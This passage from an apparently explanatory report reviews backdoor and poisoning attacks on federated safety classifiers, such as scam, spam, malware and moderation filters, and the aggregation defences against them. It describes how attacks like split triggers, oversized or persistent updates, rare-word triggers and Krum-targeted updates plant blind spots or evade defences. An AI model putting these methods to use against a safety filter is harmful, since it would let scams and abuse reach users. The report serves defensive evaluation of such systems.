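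Their attacker knew the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. No ordinary client sees the other clients' updates, so the result is best read as a worst case for a defence. The three best combinations of both types of defence withstood this attacker in every test. They need up to 2,000 trusted, labelled examples in the main setting, slightly fewer than an average client held. The operator of a scam filter could probably collect that many, although some researchers reject any defence that gives the server its own data.

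### BackFed: the same conditions for every attack

These papers used different numbers of clients, schedules and data, so their success rates are not comparable. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test bench with 14 attacks and 17 defences. In its main experiments, 10% of the clients were hostile, and the server sampled them at random along with the honest ones. The attack ran for 300 rounds on a model that had already converged, followed by 300 honest rounds. One task used small photographs divided among 100 clients, with ten sampled per round, and the other used handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, with 30 sampled per round.

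The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the last row, the hostile clients took part in only one round and sent oversized updates.

| Attack | Photographs, plain averaging | Photographs, clipping | Handwriting, plain averaging | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed trigger, repeated rounds | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Trigger split among clients (DBA) | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
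| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Trigger from a trained generator (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| One fixed trigger, one round, oversized updates | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |

Clipping almost eliminated the attack that depended on oversized updates but did little against most of the others. It shortens only updates that exceed a length limit, so it does not affect hostile clients that send updates of ordinary length round after round. The favourable result in Sun and colleagues therefore holds for the enlarged updates they tested, but it does not extend to an attacker who controls a tenth of the clients and sends ordinary-length updates over many rounds.

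One tenth is a high share of hostile members to assume. It is 100 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false data from phones, and 1,000 times their maximum for altered updates. Ten hostile members out of 100 is more plausible in a small federation with weak identity checks. For a fleet of a million phones, the table is useful for comparing attacks but not for predicting how often any of them would succeed.

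Splitting the trigger among hostile clients worked less well than giving them all the same one, which contradicts the original DBA paper. Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the hostile clients participated. DBA became stronger and lasted longer when those clients took part together, as in the original tests. Neurotoxin and Chameleon also depended on whether the hostile clients trained on the same data, a condition earlier papers had largely ignored. If each client has its own data, their updates point in different directions, and honest training erases the backdoor more easily.

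The optimised triggers look most alarming partly because they also work as adversarial examples, small changes to an input that mislead even a clean model. On the photographs, their success rate was up to 60% before any hostile client had begun to poison the model. An evaluator who does not measure the clean model first would attribute the full 100% success rate to the backdoor. These attacks also require the hostile clients to coordinate during training, and the attacker has to alter every input that should get through.

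Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from errors in earlier code. A3FL's published code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this made the attack markedly less effective. Neurotoxin used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. A mistake in the code for another attack, 3DFed, severely weakened the defence that the attack was supposed to evade.

BackFed's commentary needs checking against its results. It ranks Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, as the best of six screening methods, but its experiments gave Multi-Krum the number of hostile updates in each round. Another of the six, BackdoorIndicator, held A3FL to 17.2% on the photographs, which contradicts the commentary's claim that optimised triggers defeated all six methods. However, only about one in eight of the updates BackdoorIndicator flagged was hostile.

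### When every client takes part

Full participation is closer to the situation of a few banks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested it in 2,040 settings, combining 15 attacks with 17 defences, two image datasets, two training algorithms, and even and uneven data. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.) Seven of the attacks aimed to produce particular wrong answers. The figures below are averages over the defences, the algorithms and both kinds of data.

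| Attack | Success on photographs | Success on digits |
|---|---|---|
| One shared trigger (BadNets) | 74.2% | 73.3% |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 63.3% | 39.6% |
| Model replacement with oversized updates | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 25.5% | 52.2% |
| False labels, no trigger | 9.1% | 26.6% |

The simplest backdoor did best. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many settings in the elaborate attacks, which have to be tuned for each dataset and algorithm. Their averages show that a complicated attack seldom transfers without tuning, but they don't rule out that a determined attacker could tune it.

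False labels without a trigger most closely resemble false "not spam" reports, and they had little success on photographs. Given the work on handwritten 7s, this result would be expected for any common class, but the test did not cover the case of a narrow spam campaign that few honest clients have seen.

On the digits, clipping again achieved very little, lowering the average attack success rate from 76.7% with plain averaging to 75.6%. The best result, 18.8%, came from FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data. Results were worse when the clients' data was uneven. Zhang and colleagues scored each defence by adding the share of ordinary accuracy it preserved to the share of targeted inputs it protected, so a perfect score was 2. The leading defences scored about 1.8 with even data and 1.6 with uneven data, and the researchers concluded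 that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. That finding applies to safety classifiers, whose clients nearly always hold uneven data.

### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

DBA's reputation rested on comparing several hostile clients that each had a piece of a trigger with one hostile client that had all of it. Both the trigger and the number of attackers differ in that comparison. Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers.

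They then ran that comparison themselves. They planned 875 training runs on image data, and 20 in the main experiment did not finish. In the basic design, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and either one or four of the 100 were hostile. The four either all used the whole trigger or used one piece each. Everything else stayed the same within a comparison, including the order in which the server selected clients. Training continued for 100 honest rounds after the attack.

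Adding attackers raised the success rate in every repetition of all 30 comparisons, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest increases came from a variant with 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions could be tuned equally. Whether splitting helped depended partly on how the pieces were arranged in the image, and the arrangement from the original DBA paper did not consistently help.

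Lian and colleagues also recreated DBA's setting, in which each attacker sends one enlarged update. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger had a success rate 8.5 points higher than one attacker who used the whole trigger, which reproduces the published advantage. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger had a success rate 22.8 points higher than the single attacker, and one attacker who poisoned the model four times came within 6.1 points of that result. The number of poisoned updates explained most of the effect, so an operator gains more from limiting how many clients one person can enrol than from looking for signs of a divided trigger.

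Splitting the trigger does matter for testing a model. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, a single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the complete trigger could therefore miss inputs that activate the backdoor with just a piece of it.

In the same experiments, clipping with noise lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point, but the whole trigger still succeeded 71.5% of the time on photographs. FLAME, which groups similar updates, discards the outliers and then clips and adds noise, reduced that to 27.7%. In BackFed, a fixed trigger reached 84.2% on the same photographs despite FLAME, more than under plain averaging. The two studies used different hostile shares (4% and 10%), training settings and triggers, so a defence's score in one paper depends on the experimental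 setup as well as the defence.

Attempts to repair the finished model also gave inconsistent results. Lian and colleagues found that retraining on clean data left the backdoors in place, but Fenaux and colleagues found that every undefeated combination of defenses included a clipped form of retraining. One likely reason is that the first study used 100 clean images and the second used up to 2,000.

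Lian and colleagues used only visible patches on images, ran each setting five times, and designed the supplementary experiments after seeing the main results. The finding about extra attackers is consistent enough to hold despite these limits. The finding about arrangement is more tentative and may have no equivalent in text.

### A checklist for reading an attack paper

Many papers omit the details that an evaluator needs most. Lian and colleagues checked 15 peer-reviewed papers that use DBA as a standard test. The gaps they found appear below, each with the question it concerns.

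- What share of the clients was hostile, and how many clients is that? Four of the 15 papers do not say how many clients carried out the attack. A share of 10% may mean ten accounts or 100,000 phones.
- Did the server sample the hostile clients at random, or did the researchers place them in every round? Eight of the 15 papers leave this open. If a server samples ten of 100 clients, one hostile client takes part in a tenth of the rounds on average, and forcing it into every round gives it ten times as many chances.
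- How did the researchers divide the data? Results from even data are likely to flatter a defence. It also matters whether honest clients held correct examples of the target and whether the hostile clients shared a dataset.
- What was the task, and what counted as success? The paper should give the success rate on an unpoisoned model, the number of distinct test items and the ordinary accuracy at the same moment. For a split trigger, it should also report each piece separately, which none of the 15 papers did.
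- What happened after the last hostile update? Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors, 12 report no period of purely honest training, so their figures show success during an attack and not persistence. If the operator releases a model every week, the number of honest rounds before the next release is the relevant test period.
- Which defence did the attack face, and did the attacker know its settings? An attack that fails against clipping may simply have used oversized updates. A defence that succeeds may have had clean data or a correct count of the hostile clients, and its cost in ordinary accuracy belongs beside the attack success rate.

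## Check the evidence on moderation, scam and other text classifiers

Almost all the attack results so far come from small photographs and handwritten digits. Safety classifiers work on messages, call transcripts or web pages, where people dispute the labels and the content to be detected keeps changing. Researchers have corrupted the training of federated detectors for harmful posts, SMS spam and Android malware, but measured only general damage to the detectors. Others have planted backdoors in federated text models unrelated to safety. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a federated detector of hate speech, spam, scams or bank fraud and counted the harmful items that got through. A little-known one may exist, but an evaluator can't count on finding a direct precedent.

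### Reversed labels on Mastodon

Zia and colleagues' moderation system, FedMod, comes closest to a federated moderator under attack. Its data are 219,577 posts that 44,840 people wrote between March and June 2023 on 50 of 11,516 Mastodon servers, 25 with more users than average and 25 with fewer. Each server trains its own copy of a multilingual language model on its 128 labelled posts. It then selects peers, two by default, whose users discuss similar subjects, as measured by the overlap in trending hashtags, and averages their parameters with its own. This process repeats every 24 hours. Because there is no central server, each server needs its own defence against bad peers.

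Servers training together achieved a higher average macro-F1 score than those training alone on all three tasks. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 for harmful posts, from 0.69 to 0.73 for posts by bots and from 0.53 to 0.58 for posts that need a content warning. The relative gain on harmful posts was 12.69%. It grew to 14.54% when labels were randomly reversed to imitate careless moderators, because averaging cancels some of the mistakes that servers make independently.

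They then deliberately made the servers disagree. In the milder test, half of the servers counted a post as harmful only if Perspective API scored it above 0.8, while the others kept the threshold of 0.5. The average score of the servers that kept 0.5 fell by 2.73%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

In the harsher test, some servers reversed every label, marking harmful posts as harmless and vice versa. When a quarter of the servers did this, the other servers' average score fell by 8.21% but stayed 4.68% above what they scored when training alone. When half did it, collaboration was worse than training alone.

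The small number of peers helps to explain the turning point. A server with two peers averages three models. If servers chose their peers at random and a quarter of all servers had reversed their labels, about 6% of the honest servers would choose two peers with reversed labels, and those peers would supply two thirds of the average. If half of all servers had reversed their labels, this would happen to about a quarter of the honest servers. FedMod chooses peers by hashtag, which may change these figures. With ten peers, one hostile peer would supply an eleventh of the average instead of a third. Zia and colleagues tried ten peers, which improved the harmful-content score by 4.22%, but they ran the reversal test only with two.

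The reversal test measures general damage and cannot reveal a hidden blind spot. A server that reverses all its labels makes its peers' models worse on every kind of post, so the average score falls. An attacker who wanted one campaign to pass would label everything else correctly, and might even raise the score. An average server in the dataset had about 4,400 posts and tested its model on a fifth of them. About 66 of those 880 test posts would be harmful. If three of the 66 belonged to a campaign that the model had been trained to miss, recall on that server would fall by at most 4.5 percentage points. The average over 50 servers would barely change if the campaign appeared on only a few.

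Zia and colleagues call the reversal test deliberately unrealistic, since moderators of honest servers would rarely hold opposite views of what is harmful. But they warn that malicious servers might reverse labels to undermine others, and they leave reputation schemes and safer ways of choosing peers to later work. Hashtags are a poor basis for trust because they reflect what a server's users talk about, not how its moderator labels posts.

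### Detectors tested for privacy and accuracy only

Several other prototypes treat privacy leaks as the main threat. Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2022) describe an early example in *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation*. A browser add-on collects the tweets a user sees, the user and a labelling program label them, and the device trains a detector of harmful tweets. They simulated this by dividing a public dataset of about 86,000 tweets among artificial clients, each with the same number of tweets and the same share of harmful ones. With 50 clients of 1,000 tweets each, the detector reached an AUC of about 83%, roughly ten points below central training. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random harmful tweet higher than a random normal one.) Their threat model covers only dishonest clients that try to extract other people's data, and they did not test poisoning.

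Their results do show that an unpoisoned detector can miss many harmful tweets even when its average scores are high. When 10% of each client's tweets were harmful, average precision, recall and F1, weighted by class size, were all 95%, but recall on the harmful tweets alone was 50%. Giving the clients equal numbers of harmful and normal tweets raised that recall to 77% but lowered precision on harmful tweets from 82% to 40%.

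In *Privacy Preserving Voice Phishing Detection using Federated Learning*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) trained a detector of Korean voice phishing on call transcripts divided evenly among eight clients. In their design, a phone turns each incoming call into text, checks it for phishing and stores it with a label from Snorkel, a tool for labelling data automatically. They did not test poisoning either, but their labelling method could create a blind spot without an attacker. If all the phones label calls in the same way and that method misses a new kind of scam, every phone will train the model to treat the scam as harmless, and no client will supply correct labels to dilute the error.

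The most recent of these prototypes reads the source code of web pages in an Android browser and warns the user of phishing. Dogan, Buyuktanir and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an Effective Federated Learning-Based Defense System Against Phishing Attacks*, trained it with five simulated clients that held different mixes of pages and took part in every round. Federated training raised accuracy from 86.02% to 87.76%. They hypothesized that secure aggregation, together with adjustments on the clients, reduces the risk of poisoning, but they report no experiment on this and list protection against poisoning as future work. Secure aggregation alone would be more likely to hide a poisoned update than to stop it. The system also checks cryptographically that each update is authentic and intact. This prevents tampering on the way to the server, but an update from a client that trained on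 false labels would still pass.

### Poisoned spam and malware detectors

The evidence on SMS spam is more direct. *FedSpam* (Sidhpura, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed federated spam detection as a way to protect privacy. Two later studies from the University of Science and Technology of China also examined poisoning.

In the first study, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for SMS spam and Android malware. They considered it realistic for an attacker to control up to 5% of clients when supplying false data and up to 1% when altering updates. These limits are 50 and 100 times those Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for phones, yet the damage was small. False data lowered accuracy by at most 0.14%. Altered updates had a negligible effect on the malware detector and lowered the spam detector's accuracy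 by up to 1.52%. Trimmed Mean, an aggregation rule that drops extreme values before averaging, reduced that loss to 0.09%.

These results are reassuring about sabotage, but Bi and colleagues, like Shejwalkar and colleagues, left out the targeted attacks that a scammer would prefer. They regarded untargeted attacks as harder to carry out and a great threat to real systems. A loss of 0.14% does not rule out a blind spot. In a test of 10,000 messages it means 14 more errors, which could be scattered at random or make up every message of one small campaign.

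The second study, *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), did include a backdoor test. It gathered 76,577 spam messages posted on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023. Federated training with 200 simulated phones, 20 of which took part in each round, reached 98.56% accuracy, compared with 98.91% for central training. In the backdoor test, false spam reports taught a detector to flag harmless messages with a chosen pattern, such as those from a well-known organisation. The attack succeeded up to 54.12% of the time when 1% of the spam messages were poisoned.

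An operator with a fixed test set should notice this attack, although Li and colleagues call it stealthy because it lowered overall accuracy by only 1.58%. The detector was wrong about 1.1% of the time without the attack, so a drop of that size more than doubles its errors. The attack also aimed to cause false alarms, and missed scams may be easier or harder to cause. The researchers give the size of the attack as a share of messages instead of clients, so an operator cannot tell from the result how much averaging over many phones would weaken it.

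Augello, De Paola and Lo Re (2026), in *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, corrupted far more of the data, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. They used 78,137 Android apps, training the detector on those released before 2016 and testing it on later ones. Of the 100 simulated clients, some were honest but careless with labels, while others were "Sybils" (fake clients under one attacker's control) that reversed every label. The attacker could not alter updates directly.

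The Fed-RoSeC defence groups clients by the similarity of their updates, sets suspicious groups aside and uses the shared model to correct those clients' labels. It can often identify hostile clients even when they are the majority, because their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. In runs that began with 20%, 55% and 76% wrong labels, it reduced the share to below 10%. It also kept the overall F1 score well above that of plain averaging under heavy corruption.

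Augello and colleagues mention that an attacker may want to get particular malware past the detector, but they simulated attackers who mislabel everything and measured success over all apps. A client that mislabels only one family of malware would send an update much closer to an honest one, and the study does not show whether Fed-RoSeC would exclude that client.

Correcting labels could even help such an attacker. Fed-RoSeC flags a label as suspect when the shared model's prediction differs strongly from it. Once the model has learned to classify one kind of malware as harmless, its predictions will also differ from correct "malicious" labels on that malware, and the method may change those labels to "harmless". Fed-RoSeC relabels data only at clients it has already flagged, which limits the harm, but those may include honest clients with unusual data.

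### Backdoors in other text models

The clearest evidence of planted blind spots in text comes from models that are not safety classifiers. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues showed that a carefully tuned attack could make a federated model misclassify easy inputs that hardly occur in training or test data. The tasks included image recognition, next-word prediction and sentiment analysis. In the sentiment task, the model learned to classify positive tweets about one seldom-mentioned person as negative. The tweets needed no added trigger, and an ordinary test set would be unlikely to contain any of them.

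Wang and colleagues also proved that, in general, a model can resist backdoors only if it also resists adversarial examples. Nobody knew how to guarantee that resistance at the time. They concluded that an efficient method for detecting every backdoor is unlikely to exist. Both results concern the worst case, so an operator who knows which kinds of harmful content matter most can still test the model on them directly.

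Labelling the sentiment of tweets resembles moderation, since both sort short, informal texts into two classes. A small scam campaign or a dialect that few clients write could be as rare in the training data as tweets about that person. But a scam campaign has to reach many people to make money, and as it spreads, more recipients can report it. If the filter is trained on those reports, a blind spot for a successful scam tends to be corrected. Abuse in a minority dialect may stay rare for years while seriously harming the people who read that dialect, and a blind spot for it would last longer.

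*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) found that backdoors triggered by rare words are feasible in federated text classification and in models that turn one text into another. The attacker has to take over clients and alter their updates, and must also include the trigger word in every text that should get through. Once the first few cases are discovered, defenders can search for that word.

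A lack of data may partly explain why direct tests on safety classifiers are missing. Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026), in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, reviewed 119 papers and found that the public datasets are often limited in size, variety and the period they cover. According to Li and colleagues, almost all earlier SMS spam detectors relied on one collection from 2012 with 747 spam messages. Dividing those messages among 200 simulated phones would give each phone an average of fewer than four, too few to represent separate scam campaigns. Li and colleagues also said that very few studies of poisoned text classifiers had looked at security tasks.

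### What carries over from images

The server averages and clips model updates in the same way for image and text classifiers, so the main conditions found in the image experiments should also hold for text. Attacks should work better when the attacker sends oversized updates and participates often, and worse when honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs being targeted. The success rates don't transfer to text because they depend on the model, the trigger and the data. For example, an attacker can change the colours of an image very slightly, but has to change whole words in a scam message and keep it persuasive.

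Poisoning may be harder to notice in a safety classifier than in an image model, in part because honest moderators disagree about which posts are harmful, while images such as handwritten digits leave far less room for disagreement. The Mastodon data give an idea of how much moderators might disagree. Raising Perspective API's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the share of posts it marks as harmful from 7.48% to 2.71%, so nearly two thirds of the posts marked as harmful at 0.5 are no longer marked at 0.8.

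Scams also change, so a detector that begins to miss them may simply be out of date. Li and colleagues trained a detector on the 2012 collection, and its recall fell from 99.03% to below 80% on spam from 2018 to 2023. *Defending Against Text-Based Social Engineering Attacks Using Federated Adversarial Learning* (Iram, Nahiyan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lasting success of phishing and scam messages to attackers who constantly adapt their language. An operator who sees one campaign getting through would suspect new wording long before sabotage, and new wording would usually be the cause.

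The table gives the share of harmful items that each detector missed with no attacker present. The studies used different data, so the table does not rank the detectors.

| Detector | Missed without an attack |
|---|---|
| SMS spam, federated (Bi and colleagues) | 1.0% |
| Phishing pages, federated (Dogan and colleagues) | 17.5% |
| Voice-phishing calls, federated (Yoon and colleagues) | 21.5% |
| Harmful tweets, federated (Leonidou and colleagues) | 23% to 50%, depending on the clients' mix of tweets |
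| SMS spam from 2018 to 2023, trained on the 2012 collection (Li and colleagues) | More than 20% |

A planted blind spot is harder to notice when the detector already misses a fifth of what it should catch. A low miss rate can also be misleading. The SMS collections that Li and colleagues used contain more spam than legitimate messages, unlike the messages on a real phone. Their centrally trained detector caught over 99% of spam, but when they added ordinary tweets as harmless examples, it flagged 70.79% of the harmless texts in the test.

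Rare languages and dialects have the fewest honest examples to offset a false label. The Mastodon posts are in 17 languages, but English and German account for 93% of them. Of the 128 labelled posts on a server with the average mix, about nine would be in the other 15 languages, fewer than one per language. A handful of false labels could outnumber all the correct ones in one of these languages. An operator can look for these gaps without simulating an attack, by asking each client how many confirmed examples it holds for each language and type of harm.

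Pretraining may also limit an attack. FedMod and the detectors in *SpamDam* start from language models already trained on large amounts of general text. Such a model may recognise a rare scam by its resemblance to common ones, which would make an attack harder. Pretraining gives no immunity, though, since the experiments with rare trigger words also attacked language models. Nobody appears to have measured how much pretraining protects a federated safety classifier.

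Frequent retraining gives honest clients more chances to overwrite a backdoor and a persistent attacker more chances to renew it. Which effect is stronger depends on whether correctly labelled examples of the missed content keep arriving. Zia and colleagues leave to future research how their models would develop over many months.

A scam that gets past a poisoned classifier may still be stopped if other filters examine the same message, as the Korean banks' own detectors and Google's link checks do. If the poisoned classifier passes 90% of a campaign's messages and a second, independent filter stops 70% of those, 27% of the messages arrive. The second filter may stop far fewer if both learn from the same false reports.

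An attacker can also evade a filter without tampering with its training. Li and colleagues got 6.80% of spam messages past their detector with a single change that readers cannot see, and 20% with up to five such changes. Poisoning a federation takes more time and effort, so it would appeal mainly to an attacker who repeatedly needs to get most of a campaign through.

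## Choose how client updates are combined

With plain averaging, a single client can move the shared model anywhere if clients may send updates of any size. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that adds updates with fixed weights. (Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way "Byzantine".) Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a formula that limits or leaves out unusual updates. No such formula can reliably tell a hostile update from an unusual honest one, so an operator also has to check how each rule affects honest clients.

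### One parameter, five clients

Suppose five equally weighted clients propose to change one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The table shows the change that each of the main rules produces from these values. The Krum and Multi-Krum results assume that the server expects one hostile client.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Adds the values and divides by five | 2.8 |
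| Clipping with a limit of 1 | Shortens 1.1 and 10 to 1, then averages | 0.98 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the lowest and highest, averages the other three | 1.03 |
| Krum | Picks the value closest to its two nearest neighbours | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the four values with the best Krum scores | 1.0 |
| FLTrust, if the server's own update is 1.0 | Rescales every value to 1.0, then averages | 1.0 |

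The median would stay at 1.0 and the trimmed mean would stay between 0.97 and 1.03 whatever the fifth client sent in place of 10. A real update changes millions of parameters. The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while clipping, Krum and FLTrust treat each update as a whole.

### Clipping

The server, or the client's own software, shortens every update that exceeds a limit M and then averages as usual:

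Δₖ′ = Δₖ · min(1, M / ‖Δₖ‖)

Here Δₖ is the update from client k, and ‖Δₖ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Clipping does not change the update's direction.

With 100 equally weighted clients and a limit of 1, one client can move the model by at most 0.01 per round, and five together by at most 0.05. But five clients pushing in the same direction every round could move it by a total of 1 after 20 rounds if honest clients' updates didn't counteract them, and those updates counteract them least on rare content. In a federation of phones where an average round has one hostile update among 1,000, hostile updates could move the model by at most about 0.5 over 500 rounds.

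These bounds depend on giving every client equal weight. If updates are instead weighted by how many examples each client reports, a client can gain influence by exaggerating its count. Fenaux and colleagues found this flaw in Multi-Metrics, a defence that scores updates on several measures of distance.

Clipping does not require honest clients to resemble one another, but it lets a hostile client send an update as large as the limit allows in every round. When Fenaux and colleagues simulated this with 20 clients, one hostile client achieved an attack success rate of 90.5%. They concluded that one hostile client is enough for the attack to succeed at any limit that leaves the model usable. That client was 5% of the federation, which is a far larger hostile share than anyone expects among phones but smaller than the share of one hostile bank in a federation of three.

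### Median and trimmed mean

The median rule takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a share β from each end and averages the rest. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines the two as follows for parameter j and m clients:

median: gⱼ = med(Δ₁ⱼ, …, Δₘⱼ)

trimmed mean: gⱼ = (sum of the values left after trimming) / ((1 − 2β) · m)

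Both rules need an honest majority, and β must be at least the hostile share of clients, which an operator rarely knows. A server that prepares for 20% hostile clients discards 40% of the values for every parameter, even when nobody is attacking.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved how far these rules can stray from the right answer. If each of m clients holds n examples and a share α of the clients is hostile, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

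α/√n + 1/√(nm)

and the median adds a further 1/n but needs weaker assumptions. The first term is the damage that hostile clients can do. It shrinks as clients hold more data, because honest updates then agree more closely and leave less room to hide.

The median's extra 1/n term matters for phones. With 25 examples per phone and 0.1% of phones hostile, the attack term is 0.0002 and the 1/n term is 0.04. With three banks holding 10,000 examples each, one of them hostile, the attack term is 0.0033 and the 1/n term is only 0.0001. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constants, but they suggest that a median over phones could do more harm than the attack it prevents.

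Model size is also a problem, because an attacker can cause small shifts in every parameter that are harmless individually but add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions about the honest updates, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the best possible rules avoid this. For a model of 172 million parameters, like the one in FedMod, that factor is about 13,000, though it describes the worst case rather than a typical attack.

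### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the others. If the server expects up to f hostile clients among m, it measures the distance between every pair of updates and gives each one a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum runs over the m − f − 2 updates nearest to update i, and the server applies the update with the lowest score to the shared model. The score leaves out distant updates because Blanchard and colleagues showed that if the server chose the update closest to all the others, two hostile clients could cooperate to get one of their updates selected.

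Krum requires more than 2f + 2 clients, where f is the number of hostile clients. Its proof also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that their updates agree closely. With 20 clients, four of them hostile, the proof requires the true average update to be more than 9.5 times as long as the typical distance between an honest update and that average. This condition is harder to meet when data differs between clients, and also near the end of training, when the average update becomes short.

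Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates, often m − f of them, and therefore uses more of the clients' data. Practitioners have long preferred it, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure a rule by κ*, the largest possible value of

(distance from the result to the honest average)² / (average squared distance of honest updates from their own average)

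For 20 clients, four of them hostile, the formulas put κ* between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum and between 1.3 and 7.8 for Krum. No rule can achieve a κ* below 0.33. The square root of κ* limits how far the combined update can lie from the honest clients' average, measured in multiples of their typical spread. Multi-Krum's result can therefore lie up to 2.1 times the spread away, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.58 times. Because these limits scale with the spread, they loosen as the clients' data becomes more uneven.

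### Comparison with a trusted dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that the other rules fail because the server has no update it can trust. In their method, the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it each round as if it were a client. It then compares the direction of each client's update with that of its own update, Δ₀:

trust score: Tₖ = max(0, cos θₖ)

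combined update: g = ‖Δ₀‖ · Σ Tₖ · (Δₖ / ‖Δₖ‖) / Σ Tₖ

Here θₖ is the angle between client k's update and the server's. The client's trust score is near 1 when the two updates point in nearly the same direction, and falls to 0, leaving the client with no influence, when they are at right angles or point away from each other. The server also rescales every client update to the length of its own, so a large update gives a client no advantage.

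One hundred root examples were enough in most of the tests, but only when combined with the clients' updates. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the root dataset was wrong 21% of the time, compared with 5% when the clients took part.

The root dataset has to resemble the clients' data. On small photographs in ten classes, the error rate without any attack was 18% when the root dataset was balanced and 21% when 60% of it came from one class. When 80% came from one class, the error rate was 90%, no better than guessing. A balanced root dataset would be much harder to assemble for a scam detector, because there are no labelled examples of a scam that has only just appeared.

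### What the guarantees cover

The proofs for these rules show that training still approaches a good model, or that the combined update stays near the honest average, when a limited number of updates are arbitrary. The bound for FLTrust holds for any number of hostile clients, but it assumes that the clients and the server draw their data from the same source and that the training error has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks in general. None of these proofs rules out a narrow backdoor in the finished model. A backdoor changes the answers to very few inputs, so a backdoored model can be close to the honest one and almost as accurate.

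In Cao and colleagues' tests on the photographs, 20% of the clients sent enlarged updates to plant a backdoor. With the median, the error rate on ordinary pictures was 25%, the same as without an attack, yet the backdoor worked 96% of the time. It also worked 96% of the time with the trimmed mean, but only 7% with Krum and 2% with FLTrust. On pictures of clothing, the same attack succeeded 5% of the time with the median and 85% with the trimmed mean. A rule's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

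Krum's 7% also depends on the attack, which was not tailored to Krum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the server uses Krum can exploit it with a tiny fraction of the clients. Krum then uses only the backdoored update, so no honest updates dilute it.

### What the rules take from honest minorities

In the five-client example, the value of 10 might come from an honest client whose users are the first to receive a new scam. The median, trimmed mean and Krum would discard the information the classifier needed in every round until enough other clients' users received the same scam.

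The loss can be total for a rare language. Text models usually have parameters for particular words, and these barely change in training on messages that don't contain the word. If only one client in five has messages in a language, the proposed changes to a parameter for one of its words might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Plain averaging gives 2, but the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum all give 0, so the model never learns the word. Clipping with a limit of 1 gives 0.2, which adds up to 2 after ten rounds. This lets the model learn from an honest minority, though a patient attacker can benefit from the same gradual accumulation.

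With 100 clients and 10% trimmed from each end, up to ten clients can share a language without having any effect on these parameters.

FLTrust reduces a minority's influence more gradually. If four clients have trust scores of 0.8 and a fifth has a score of 0.1 because the root dataset contains nothing like its messages, the fifth client's weight is 0.1/3.3, or 3%, instead of the 20% it would have under equal weighting.

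Even without an attacker, these defenses can raise the error rate. When Cao and colleagues divided photographs unevenly among clients, the error rate was 16% with plain averaging, 18% with FLTrust, 24% with the trimmed mean, 25% with the median and 54% with Krum. The differences were smaller on motion data from the smartphones of 30 people, which was naturally uneven. The error rate there was 3% with plain averaging, 4% with FLTrust and the trimmed mean, 5% with the median and 12% with Krum.

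Those averages do not show which clients lost accuracy. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, attribute the losses to existing rules mistaking honest outliers for attackers. They note that one excluded client may hold most of the examples of a class. In their tests on digits, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean performed better as the data became more evenly spread across clients. FLTrust was steadier but still fell short, which they attribute to a root dataset too small to represent very different clients. They were promoting a competing defence and did not measure accuracy for each client, so the size of the harm to minorities remains unknown. An operator can measure it by training without an attacker, once with plain averaging and once with the robust rule, and comparing recall for each language and type of scam.

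### Results with uneven data

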